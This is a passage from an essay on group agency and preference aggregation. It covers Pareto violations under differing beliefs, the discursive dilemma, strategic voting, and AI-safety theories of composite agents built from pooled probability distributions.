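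A group that averages their beliefs gives each man a 50 per cent chance, at which each can expect

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2.$$

The group refuses a duel that both of its members want.

The choice of an average matters less than it may seem. Whoever wins, the two men's utilities add up to −4, so a group that weighs them equally will refuse the duel whatever it believes about their marksmanship. To approve it, the group has to favour one of them. Suppose that it gives the first man's utility a weight of $w$ and the second man's a weight of $1 - w$. Even if it adopts the first man's belief that he has an 85 per cent chance, the duel has a positive value for the group only if

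$$0.85\,(6w - 5) + 0.15\,(1 - 6w) > 0,$$

which requires $w$ to be above about 0.976. If losing were slightly worse, so that the two men only just agreed to fight, the required weight would approach 1. As long as the group's belief lies between theirs, respecting every agreement of this kind means taking over one man's goals entirely, and his beliefs with them.

### One belief, one set of goals

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They consider a group that maximises expected utility, whose beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and whose values depend only on its members' values. If the group also adopts any belief that all members share, and never chooses an option over one that every member prefers, then its beliefs must be those of a single member.

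A theorem Mongin published in 1995 doesn't assume separate procedures. It assumes that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities, and that the members differ enough in beliefs and tastes. If the group respects every unanimous strict preference, it has to copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. According to Metschl's *Agents in Discord*, the group copies one member's utilities if no member's probabilities are a weighted average of the others', and one member's probabilities if no member's utilities are a mixture of the others'. No group preference satisfies a stronger Pareto condition that also covers cases where some members are indifferent. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem because it deals with lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts.

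When members differ in beliefs and goals, a group that acts on one set of probabilities and one utility function, and has copied neither from a member, must sometimes overrule its members' unanimous preferences, which is a Pareto violation. Such a group resembles an agent on List and Pettit's definition more closely than a group with no settled view of its own, so agency in this setting can lead to Pareto violations. But many things that are not agents also produce them, so a violation alone does not show that a group is an agent.

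In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) finds that a group can be an orthodox rational agent, which maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Under mild conditions, such a group must take a weighted sum of its members' values and combine their probabilities by a kind of geometric average. The group would fully meet decision theory's standard for a rational agent, but someone who knew its members' beliefs and values, and the weights, could still calculate its preferences.

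### Should the group defer?

Mongin argues against the Pareto principle as a rule for how societies ought to choose. Someone who chooses on behalf of others needs reasons, he argues, and a bare preference is not a reason. The reasons have to come from the members, and in a case of spurious unanimity the members' reasons conflict, so their agreement supports neither option. Gilboa and colleagues likewise claim only that the men's agreement is no argument for the duel, not that society should forbid it.

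In an earlier draft, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) point out that any single probability would make at least one of the duellists back down, so at least one of them must be wrong. They compare the case with Mary, who prefers coffee to tea and picks the cup she believes contains coffee. Everyone else is sure she has mixed up the cups, but they don't care which one she takes. Her choice counts as better for one person and worse for none, yet it would be odd to cite this as a reason for society to want her to take that cup.

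Mongin extends the objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. Cynics welcome the first effect and put up with the second, while sentimentalists do the reverse. They all vote for the bridge, but Mongin still denies that their agreement settles anything. This goes rather far. By the same reasoning, a buyer and a seller's agreement to a sale would count for nothing, since the buyer wants the goods and the seller wants to be rid of them.

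Some defend the principle even when beliefs conflict. *Utilitarianism with Prior Heterogeneity* (Billot and Vergopoulos, 2014) describes a father who can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study for whichever child does better in the next school test. The short degree is worth 3 to a child, the long course is worth 8 and getting nothing is worth 0. Each child thinks they have only a one-in-three chance of winning, so they value the gamble at about 2.7 and prefer the short degrees. The father overrules them because he knows that one child will get 8, which is more than the total of 6 from two short degrees. The arithmetic is the same as in the duel, with pessimism in place of optimism, but overruling the members seems much harder to justify here.

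Billot and Vergopoulos preserve the Pareto condition by having the father add up each child's expected utility as that child calculates it. The gamble then totals about 5.3, which is less than the total for the short degrees. But the father no longer acts on any single view of who will do better in the test.

Others keep a single view and limit the cases in which the group must defer to its members. Gilboa and colleagues require deference only where the members agree on the probabilities of all the relevant outcomes. The group's utilities and probabilities are then both weighted sums of the members'. Metschl reports a proposal by Isaac Levi to count a preference only if the member would keep it under every other member's probabilities. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, ask whether any single belief would justify everyone's preference if they all held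 it. The duel fails all three tests, so the group need not defer to it, but the same is true of the children's choice. If the children agreed on the odds, at least one of them would have an even chance or better and would value the gamble at 4 or more.

Shared beliefs do not always remove the problem either. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study group members who consider a range of probabilities plausible and rank one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well across the entire range. For example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think an event has a probability between 20 and 80 per cent. If it happens, a reform gives Ann a utility of 30 and Bob −70; if not, it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. The status quo gives both 0. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform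 has positive expected utility for Ann at the top of the range and for Bob at the bottom. But a group that adds up their utilities loses 40 from the reform in either event, so it ranks the status quo higher, a verdict that neither member will give even though they have the same beliefs. Copies of one language model with opposed assignments could easily end up in this position.

Nehring proposes that the right answer depends on whose interests are at stake. If the two investors are risking their own money, he thinks the case for deferring to them is strong, because disagreement alone doesn't prove that either is irrational, and people arguably have a right to make their own mistakes. If they are instead trustees managing a child's money, their preferences no longer count for their own sake, and their estimates matter only as evidence about the two conditions. If the evidence on one condition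 has no bearing on the other, it doesn't matter that the trustee who is optimistic about one is pessimistic about the other. Nehring concludes that the pair may rightly invest, although a sole trustee with either one's beliefs would rightly refuse.

He suggests that taking responsibility together creates a group agency not directly reducible to the members' agency, a claim that belongs to a wider debate over whether groups have minds. The usual qualification applies, because the decision to invest follows from the trustees' four probabilities and the rule for averaging them, even though it does not follow from what each trustee would do alone.

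A group may also have a better reason than these to overrule its members, which is that together they know more than any one of them. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, put it back and keep the colour to themselves. Say that one ball in ten is white. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other person's ball is probably black, and someone who drew a black ball will say even for the same reason. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both balls were white and that the total is certainly even, although both people think odd is more likely. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to deferring wherever stated probabilities agree, pointing to cases in which the members would all change their minds if they pooled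 their private information.

Agents that work from separate documents or tool outputs are in much the same position as the people at the urn. A researcher can check for this by letting the agents share what they know and then asking them again. If the people at the urn did this, both would switch to "even" and would no longer disagree with the observer. The three agents reviewing the software update, however, could read all nine judgments and still oppose the release, and the vote on the premises would still overrule them.

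## Do inconsistent majorities prove that groups have minds of their own?

The three agents reviewing the software update ended up with a decision that all of them opposed. The best-known argument for group minds starts from a milder conflict, which needs only two premises. Suppose that three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if there was a contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q), and not otherwise. The judges disagree:

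| | p (contract) | q (breach) | p and q (liable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities accept p, accept q and reject "p and q". Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. The same problem can affect any group that judges several connected propositions, and Pettit calls this general form the discursive dilemma. If the court votes on the premises and finds the defendant liable, it overrules two of the three judges. Judge C agrees with the verdict, so this isn't a Pareto violation.

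Conflicts of this kind arise fairly easily. If the three judges decided p and q by tossing coins, the majorities would be inconsistent in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent. In a very large group of coin-tossers, the figure approaches 25 per cent. A quarter of the time, one majority accepts p and another accepts q, but only about a quarter of the members accept both, so a majority nearly always rejects "p and q". Inconsistent majorities therefore become more common as a group grows and unanimity becomes rarer, at least when judgments are this random.

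### The theorem

The problem is not peculiar to majority voting, as List and Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Take any aggregation rule that turns the members' judgments on p, q, "p and q" and the negations of all three into judgments for the group. One might want it to meet four conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every combination of judgments the members might hold, provided that each member is consistent and takes a view on everything.
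- **Anonymity.** All members count equally, so the result stays the same if two members swap their judgments.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's own judgments are consistent, and it takes a view on everything.

No rule for two or more members meets all four conditions, and the case of the three judges shows most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of votes for a proposition matters, and that the same numbers are enough for every proposition. Two judges accept p (there was a contract), two accept q (there was a breach), and two accept "not both p and q". If two votes are enough, the court accepts all three statements, which are inconsistent together. If two votes are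 not enough, the court accepts none of them. Because it must take a view on every proposition, it then has to accept their opposites: there was no contract, there was no breach, and there was both a contract and a breach. The court contradicts itself either way, and universal domain requires the rule to cover this case.

Adding members in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, extends the proof to larger odd groups. Each pair adds one vote to each side of every question, so the same contradiction follows. If half the members of an even group accept p and half reject it, "p" and "not p" have equal support, and the group must accept both or neither.

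Every actual procedure therefore breaks at least one condition:

| Rule | Contract | Breach | Liable | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on everything | yes | yes | no | collective rationality |
| Premise voting | yes | yes | yes | systematicity |
| Conclusion voting | open | open | no | collective rationality and systematicity |
| Dictatorship of Judge A | yes | no | no | anonymity |
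| "Yes" only if unanimous | no | no | no | systematicity |

Premise voting derives the verdict from the majority views of p and q, ignoring the judges' opinions on liability itself. Conclusion voting counts only those opinions, so it clears the defendant without settling why and leaves the court's judgments incomplete. A further rule could fill in the premises, but the court's view of the contract would still depend on votes about something else. The court could also choose the consistent set of judgments that has the fewest disagreements with individual judges. This also breaks systematicity, and here three sets tie at four disagreements each, so the court would need a tie-breaker.

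The unanimity rule in the last row breaks only half of systematicity. It treats "yes" and "no" differently, since a yes needs three votes and a no needs one, but the court's judgment on each proposition still depends only on the votes about that proposition. So the theorem alone doesn't force a group to stop deciding each proposition by its members' votes on it. But the contradiction returns if the judges must also rule on "p or q", because all three accept it while the unanimity rule still rejects both p and q.

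A group can also avoid the problem if its members' disagreements follow a certain pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) drops universal domain and instead assumes unidimensional alignment, which means the members can be ordered so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the majority then always agrees with the middle member, whose judgments are consistent. If Judge B rejected both premises, the judges could be ordered C, A, B, and the majority judgments would match A's. No such ordering exists for their actual judgments.

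### From the theorem to a group mind

In *Group agency*, List and Pettit use the theorem to argue that any group acting on its judgments should give up systematicity. Such a group needs consistent judgments and a view on the main questions it faces. Its members may disagree in ways that no one can foresee, and following a single member would waste what the others know. Without systematicity, the group may hold views that most or even all of its members reject, and List and Pettit conclude that we cannot understand it as a mere collection of individuals.

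They do not deny supervenience. They hold that the dependence is holistic, meaning that the group's whole set of judgments depends on the members' whole sets of judgments, but not proposition by proposition. Write $J_i(x)$ for member $i$'s judgment on proposition $x$, $J_i$ for all of that member's judgments together, and $G(x)$ and $G$ for the group's. Dependence proposition by proposition would mean that

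$$G(x) = f_x(J_1(x), \dots, J_n(x)),$$

whereas holistic dependence requires only that

$$G = F(J_1, \dots, J_n).$$

In the software review, all the agents' judgments together with the voting rule determined the group's decision, but their verdicts on the release alone did not.

List and Pettit also point out that two groups can form different attitudes even when the members of one hold the same attitudes as the members of the other. The same three judges find the defendant liable under premise voting and not liable under conclusion voting, so their opinions alone don't determine the verdict. But the voting rule is one of the relations between members, which $G = f(M, R)$ already includes, and the judges could say which rule they follow.

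Inferring irreducibility from the theorem therefore requires an extra premise, that if systematicity fails, the group's judgments can't be explained in terms of its members. Alexander and Morley (2021) identify this premise in *Accounting for groups* and reject it. A person decides whether to believe something partly by how well it fits with their other beliefs, and it is unclear why a group should have to form its beliefs one at a time to count as explicable. They also distinguish two meanings of List and Pettit's remark that we have "little chance" of tracking a group agent at the level of individuals. The remark may well be true if it means that the task is usually too laborious, but many things that are laborious to explain are reducible. If it means that such an explanation is impossible even in principle, the theorem doesn't support it.

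### Feedback

Pettit has another reason for thinking that a rational group is more than a counting procedure. Premise voting works only if someone has decided beforehand which propositions are the premises, and groups often take up questions one by one without knowing what will come next. Moen reports in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021) that Pettit favours letting members vote, see where the results conflict, and then work out together what to revise. Pettit thinks this feedback about the group's existing commitments is what makes it rational. If members only report their own opinions at each meeting, the group can end up with a contradictory record even when every member is sensible.

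Suppose the three judges vote on one question a day, following the majority unless their earlier decisions already settle the question. If they decide first that there was a contract and then that it was breached, they must find the defendant liable. If they vote on liability right after the contract, they accept the contract, reject liability, and must then deny the breach, although two of them believe it occurred. Only two of the six possible orders lead to liability. This feedback from earlier decisions makes the group consistent, but it also makes the result depend on the arbitrary order of the questions, as in the earlier example, where the committee reached y under only one order of voting.

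Feedback is still better evidence of agency than the paradox. A group that monitors and corrects its own commitments resembles Pettit's robot, which adjusts its grip when a bottle is in an unexpected position. Moen objects that the correction happens in individuals' minds, as each member bargains for their preferred outcome given what they know of the others. That may be a good reason to think the group's judgments reduce to facts about its members, but it doesn't show that the group fails to monitor itself. A team of language models might record its commitments in a shared file. A researcher could delete the file or alter an entry and see whether the team's later decisions change accordingly.

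### Members who vote strategically

Moen's main objection is that the paradox arises only if members vote sincerely, which they often have reason not to do. His example is a tenure committee with the same pattern of judgments as the court. The candidate should get tenure only if they are both a good researcher and a good teacher. Member A thinks the candidate is both, B thinks only the research is good, and C thinks only the teaching is good. Under premise voting, the candidate wins two to one on each question and gets tenure, against the wishes of B and C. But B can prevent this by voting that the research is poor, and C can prevent it by voting that the teaching is poor.

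If B and C care mainly about the conclusion, the committee refuses tenure whichever rule it uses. Under conclusion voting they vote honestly, and under premise voting they each lie about a premise. Moen argues that the rule also makes no difference if they care mainly about the reasons. Suppose that B wants the committee to recognise the candidate's research and C wants it to recognise the teaching. Under premise voting, they get this by voting honestly. Under conclusion voting, they vote for tenure despite opposing it, because a committee that grants tenure must accept both premises. The outcome depends on what the members want, not on the voting rule, so Moen sees no need for a group mind to explain it.

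The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. By voting for tenure, B gets the committee to accept that the research is good, but also that the teaching is good, which B denies. The vote makes sense only if B cares more about the premise they accept than about the one they reject. Moen also assumes that members know how many votes each proposition will get. Without that knowledge, they can't be sure that a false vote will have the effect they want.

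List and Pettit have two replies to the problem of strategic voting. The first is to match the voting rule to the members, using premise voting for people who care about the reasons and conclusion voting for people who care about the result. Moen answers that the members' preferences then decide the outcome after all. The second is to foster an ethos in which members approve of honest votes and disapprove of dishonest ones. Moen argues that this works only if each member's sincere opinion is common knowledge, members want one another's approval, and they withhold it from those who misreport. They are unlikely to withhold it when most of the group likes the result of the misreporting.

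Moen cites a theorem of Dietrich and List about rules for voting on connected propositions. It says that if a rule meets universal domain, collective rationality and a mild requirement that the group respond to its members' votes, it can be immune to manipulation only if it is a dictatorship. A rule is manipulable if some possible combination of judgments would let a member change the result by voting falsely. The theorem therefore shows that every other rule meeting these conditions leaves an opportunity for manipulation, but whether anyone takes it depends on what the members want.

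Moen (2023) argues in *Groups as fictional agents* that members can also control the outcome by choosing the questions. If B chairs the tenure committee, the candidate loses if B calls a vote only on tenure, but wins if B calls a vote on the premises instead and the others vote sincerely. In a team of AI agents, the engineer who wrote the workflow may set the questions, and the outcome may reflect the engineer's design more than the team or any of its members.

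Moen goes too far in interpreting sincere votes. If B and C vote honestly under premise voting and the candidate gets tenure, he infers that they must have cared more about a premise than about the outcome. But they might only have answered the questions they were asked. If we can infer a suitable preference after any vote, the theory rules nothing out. We could test it by finding out what the members want before they vote. A researcher could ask each AI agent for its judgments in private and compare them with its votes in the group. If the agents have no stake in the conclusion and report what they find, the result will depend on the voting rule, as List and Pettit say.

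Strategic voting can also give a group false beliefs. In another of Moen's examples, a political party will back cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts three premises: that emissions cause global warming, that cutting them won't harm the economy, and that cutting them won't intolerably restrict liberty. Two of the party's three members oppose the cuts and, to be safe, vote against every premise, including the first, which all three believe. The party then officially denies that emissions cause global warming.

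List and Pettit describe members as the group's "eyes and ears", and Moen replies that, unlike eyes and ears, members can lie. An observer who assumes that the party forms its beliefs from the evidence will be baffled by the denial and will have to look at the individuals to explain it. This limits how far one can trust the assumption that a group tracks the truth, but it doesn't seem enough to show that the party isn't an agent. People, too, sometimes deny obvious facts because accepting them would commit them to something unwelcome. Once an observer knows that the party denies inconvenient facts, its behaviour may be fairly easy to predict.

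### An accounting board from the inside

Alexander and Morley study how a real group, the International Accounting Standards Board, makes decisions. Over a hundred countries have adopted the board's rules, and companies listed in the European Union have had to follow them since 2005. The study draws on interviews with 21 people between December 2009 and September 2016, 14 of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor. They report that each of the four conditions failed at some point, for reasons that are easy to understand once one knows the people.

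Universal domain assumes that members might hold any consistent set of views. Two men, including David Tweedie, who would sit on the board himself, hand-picked all fourteen members of the first board and looked for broadly like-minded people. The board still split over "fair value" accounting, which relies heavily on current market prices. Even with this split, many possible combinations of views never came up.

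Anonymity was not maintained either. Staff members said the fair-value group had particularly forceful personalities, which allowed it to dominate discussions. Technical staff were supposed to draft the proposals independently, but some board members met with them privately, gave them text to insert word for word, or helped hire them.

The board also contradicted itself. It withdrew a proposed revision of one standard after critics noticed that the revision's definition of a liability conflicted with the board's conceptual framework, but another standard in force at the time contained a very similar definition. Alexander and Morley attribute this to the difficulty of thinking through many pages of regulation.

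Their most striking case concerns systematicity. In 1995 the board's predecessor had three years to produce a set of core standards. If it failed, the international organisation of stock-market regulators would not endorse any of its standards. The predecessor copied an American standard on financial instruments almost word for word and approved it with little discussion of the details. Its members voted for the standard because they wanted their own organisation to survive, and their opinions of the standard's individual parts mattered much less.

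These findings are better evidence about where members' votes come from than about whether a voting rule meets the four conditions. Hand-picking a board limits the views its members hold, but the voting rule might still handle other views. A forceful colleague changes how people vote, but the count can still treat everyone equally. In 1995, an ordinary tally could have recorded the members' votes on the standard, but not their reasons. Only the clashing definitions clearly violate a condition as List and Pettit state it.

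The study is more persuasive about what an explanation may include. If we describe members only by their yes-or-no judgments, much of what the board did looks mysterious, but it makes sense once we add their fears for the organisation, their loyalties and their bargains. Alexander and Morley compare this with differential equations, some of which have solutions that can't be written in elementary functions. For example, there is a function whose slope at $x$ is $e^{-x^2}$, but nobody can write it using only powers, exponentials, trigonometric functions and the like. The remedy in both cases is to enlarge the vocabulary.

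Enlarging the vocabulary also makes explanations easier to find, perhaps too easy. Alexander and Morley accept that a group's behaviour may be unpredictable from its members in isolation, because some of their traits appear only when they are with others. They claim only that the behaviour can be explained afterwards. Interviews about a single organisation readily produce such explanations but are a poor way to test them, since no one can rerun the events of 1995 without the deadline. The study does not show that all groups can be explained this way, and Alexander and Morley allow that irreducible group agents might exist. Their argument that believers in such agents should now provide an actual example seems fair.

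### Useful fictions

*Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (Pettit, 2014) rejects three versions of the view that talk of group agents is only a convenient fiction, which may seem plausible if explanations in terms of members are available. On the first, a statement such as "the company wants to expand" is a metaphor for what people in the company want. On the second, the agency really belongs to one or more individuals who speak for the group, which is how Hobbes thought of the state. On the third, the group agent is a modelling device, like the "desires" that scholars of international relations give to countries when they model an arms race.

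Hobbes held that when an assembly speaks for a group, the voice of the majority counts as the voice of all. Moen reports Pettit's reply that the majority's views may not be coherent, so a group that needs coherent views cannot simply adopt what most of its members think. This is a good reply to anyone who takes a group's attitudes to be a summary of its members' attitudes, but a weaker one to anyone who takes them to result from what the members think, what they want and the rules they work under. Against the view that group agency is a fiction, Pettit draws on Dennett to argue that a group's agency is not fictional if the group reliably behaves as an agent with certain beliefs and desires would.

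Moen accepts that such descriptions can be useful but denies that they are true. He relies on parsimony, the principle that we should attribute no more mentality to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. If the members' beliefs and desires explain what the group does, we have no reason to attribute any to the group itself. List and Pettit accept the principle but compare the group to a person, whom we understand better by considering their beliefs than by tracing their neurons. Moen replies that the comparison fails because group members, unlike neurons, are strategic agents.

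This difference doesn't seem to settle the matter. If it did, an ant colony, whose members respond more or less mechanically, could be an agent, but a company that plans and adapts just as well could not, merely because its employees scheme. Moen's principle also makes a group's agency depend on whether we can explain the group through its members, which is a separate question. Under the functional definition, Hobbes's company with its single spokesperson is an agent even though its goals are simply the spokesperson's. Deriving a group's attitudes from facts about its members doesn't show that the group lacks those attitudes.

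The failure of systematicity also doesn't show that a group has attitudes of its own. A spreadsheet can apply premise voting to the three judges' opinions and return a verdict that two of them reject, yet it has no goals and doesn't act on the verdict. The theorem does show that knowing every member's position on a question is not, in general, enough to predict the group's position on it. Someone who also knows the members' other judgments, the rule and the group's earlier decisions may still be able to predict it.

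## Composite agents that every part endorses

In the arguments so far, the evidence for a group agent is that the group goes against its members. Some AI safety researchers start from the opposite idea that several agents become one when their arrangement satisfies them all, because satisfied members have a reason to maintain it. On this view, respect for unanimity is evidence of a group agent, and a Pareto violation suggests that the agent is breaking down.

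### A theory of agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit leads a research group that works on the mathematics of systems composed of both humans and AIs (Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, 2024). In *Hierarchical Agency*, he notes that many agents consist of other agents. For example, a corporation consists of departments, which consist of people. He has no settled criterion for when a collection is really an agent, and for now he relies on Dennett's intentional stance. He is interested in systems with at least two layers where it is useful to treat both layers as agents.

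Kulveit thinks AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of such systems. His main requirement for one is that the whole be the same kind of object as its parts. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent and so can't be a member of something larger. The committee with cyclic majorities has a similar problem, because its members have rankings but the committee as a whole doesn't.

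The theory should also represent beliefs and goals, and allow them to differ between layers. For example, a corporation might want its employees to be more loyal, or might gain agency at their expense.

Kulveit does not make endorsement a condition of agency. He observes that some people suppress many of their own motives, which he calls an "internal dictatorship", while he tries to get his own desires to "trust the whole". He hopes for a theory that can express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, and such a theory would also have to cover wholes that are unkind to them.

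### Coalitions and weighted sums

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the members' consent a larger role in his theory of coalitional agency, which he sketched in 2025. He suggests that every agent is a coalition of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, and that these smaller agents are also coalitions. Harsanyi's theorem describes one way to merge expected-utility maximisers, by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, but Ngo considers this too rigid.

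Suppose that Alice and Bob have ten cakes to divide, and each one's utility is the number of cakes they get. If Alice gets $a$ cakes and her utility has weight $w$, the merged agent maximises

$$w a + (1 - w)(10 - a).$$

When $w$ is above one half, Alice gets all the cakes, and when it is below one half, Bob does. At exactly one half every division scores 5, so a tiny outside incentive can decide the division. No weight makes an even split score higher than every other division. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes, but an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its prizes, and the loser would want to back out. Each of them also has a reason to lie about their utilities.

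Ngo therefore wants the members to bargain over procedures instead of outcomes, and to pick procedures that reward honesty, such as having one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. A larger coalition might form its beliefs through a prediction market, auction off the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. The market's prices would serve as the coalition's beliefs and the vote's result as its goals, which would make the whole an agent like its parts. Ngo offers this as a hypothesis and admits that it is still vague.

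Critics replied that merging agents should want a Pareto-optimal merger, meaning that no change could help one member without hurting another. If lotteries are available, every such merger maximises some non-negative weighted sum of the members' utilities, so Harsanyi's formula still applies. The cake example also depends on utility being linear. If each person's utility is instead the square root of the number of cakes they get, equal weights give them five each.

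Even with linear utilities, two people can both expect to benefit from a policy that gives everything to one of them each week. Suppose a weekly budget buys three cakes for whoever is cheaper to supply that week or one cake for the other person, and each is equally likely to be cheaper to supply. Splitting the budget evenly gives each person an average of one cake a week, while spending it all on whoever is cheaper to supply gives each an average of 1.5.

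Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers, but answers that such deals encourage people to misstate their costs and give anyone who learns they will get no more cake a reason to defect. His critics seem right about which merger is best if everyone keeps their word, but Ngo seems right about why it might not last if they don't. Both sides would regard a Pareto violation as a failure, because every member could gain by renegotiating.

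### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, once argued that a group can be perfectly sensible without having a utility function at all. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with a colleague, explains the argument and then retracts it. In its example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Leaving out two toppings whose rank they agree on, their utilities are:

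| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The pair will swap mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes any swap to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap away from it, so the pair keeps anchovy if it has it and refuses it otherwise. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that there are some options between which it has no preference but is not indifferent either. It can't be indifferent between anchovy and each of the other two, because then all three would have the same utility, and it prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

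Wentworth originally saw nothing wrong with such preferences, since nobody can exploit the pair by leading it through a circle of swaps. The retraction points out that John and David can do better by giving up some vetoes. Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With vetoes they refuse both swaps, and on average David gets 2 and John gets 1.5. If they agree beforehand to accept both, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so on average David gets 2.5 and John gets 2.

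If they start with anchovy three quarters of the time, the same agreement leaves David worse off, because he gives up anchovy too often. They can fix this if David waives his veto with a probability of only one third. They then get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni in place of mushroom, and each gains 0.25 on average.

*Why Not Subagents?* concludes that members with vetoes have an incentive to keep making such contracts until a single utility function describes the whole group. The argument is informal and assumes the members agree about how likely each offer is. If it is right, the members endorse the arrangement as a whole, not each choice made under it. In the example, every swap under the contract displeases either John or David, but both prefer the contract to the vetoes.

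### Pooling probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) give the most detailed mathematical treatment in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution $P_i$ over a finite set of outcomes. The idea comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favours and acts to make those predictions come true. The agent's welfare from an outcome $o$ is its log score, $\log P_i(o)$, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. Lee and colleagues choose this measure because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text.

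They compare two ways to combine the members, each with weights $\beta_i$ that sum to one:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o), \qquad P_{\log}(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Linear pooling is equivalent to picking a member at random and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling takes the weighted sum of the members' log scores for each outcome, then makes the outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of that sum. This is a softer version of the weighted sum that Ngo found too rigid, because the whole tends towards high-scoring outcomes without always choosing the best one. Both methods produce another probability distribution, so they meet Kulveit's requirement that the whole be the same kind of object as its parts.

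A member benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the pool $P$ than under its own distribution:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_o P(o) \log P_i(o) - \sum_o P_i(o) \log P_i(o) > 0.$$

Suppose two agents manage an archive and can keep a file, compress it or delete it. With equal weights and natural logarithms, the two pools compare as follows:

| | Keep | Compress | Delete | Change in each member's welfare |
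|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | |
| Member 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.088 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | +0.040 |

For the logarithmic pool, the geometric mean of 0.09 and 0.01 is 0.03, so the three outcomes score 0.90, 0.03 and 0.03. Dividing each score by their total of 0.96 gives the probabilities. Each member strongly dislikes one of the two minor outcomes. The logarithmic pool makes both minor outcomes rare and moves the probability to the outcome both members like best, whereas the linear pool gives each member more of what it dislikes.

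Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool of differing members always hurts at least one of them. They rewrite the change in welfare as

$$\Delta_i = H(P_i) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_i),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pool is from the member's distribution and is never negative. Averaging different distributions produces one that is more spread out than its components are on average. The weighted average of the changes is therefore negative, so they can't all be gains. In the archive example, the entropy rises from 0.358 to 0.394 under linear pooling but falls to 0.277 under logarithmic pooling.

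With only two outcomes, A and B, logarithmic pooling can't benefit both of two differing members either. If member $i$ gives A a probability of $x_i$ and the pool gives it $x$, then

$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i) \log \frac{x_i}{1 - x_i}.$$

A member therefore gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome a higher probability than the member does. Because $x$ always lies between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the more confident member loses if both favour A, and both lose if they favour different outcomes. For example, if two members with equal weights give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the pool gives A about 0.79, so the first member loses 0.25 and the second gains 0.08.

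Lee and colleagues show that all members can gain when there are three or more outcomes. In the groups they construct, each member is nearly certain of a shared favourite, gives a small probability to its own distinct alternative, and gives a far smaller probability to the other members' alternatives. The archive agents follow this pattern. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no choice of positive weights lets every member gain.

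### What counts as a benefit

These gains depend on the odd assumption that a member acting alone samples from its distribution, and so sometimes does things it values very little. Either archive agent could raise its welfare by 0.25, about six times its gain from the pool, by always keeping the file. If each member always chose its favourite outcome when acting alone, no pool could make any of them better off.

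Sole control is also a demanding baseline, because agents that bargain usually have to compare a deal with what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose one member gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the other gives them 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. Their logarithmic pool makes the middle outcome the most likely, at about 50 per cent, but each member loses about 0.58 compared with having sole control. By this criterion the two don't form a mutually beneficial whole, although both might gladly accept the compromise to avoid a fight.

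Another problem with representing an agent as a single distribution is that it doesn't separate what the agent expects from what it wants. An agent that is 90 per cent sure a server will crash would count as favouring the crash. List and Pettit's definition requires both kinds of state, and one distribution can't easily serve as both.

Lee and colleagues also show that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses, just as a merger might benefit a company but harm one of its departments. If the members are all slight variations on the same distribution, they can't all strictly gain. Identical copies neither gain nor lose, because the pool is the same as each copy. The theory therefore gives little support for treating a swarm of near-identical language models as a mutually beneficial whole, however well they coordinate.

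### What the theory implies for language models

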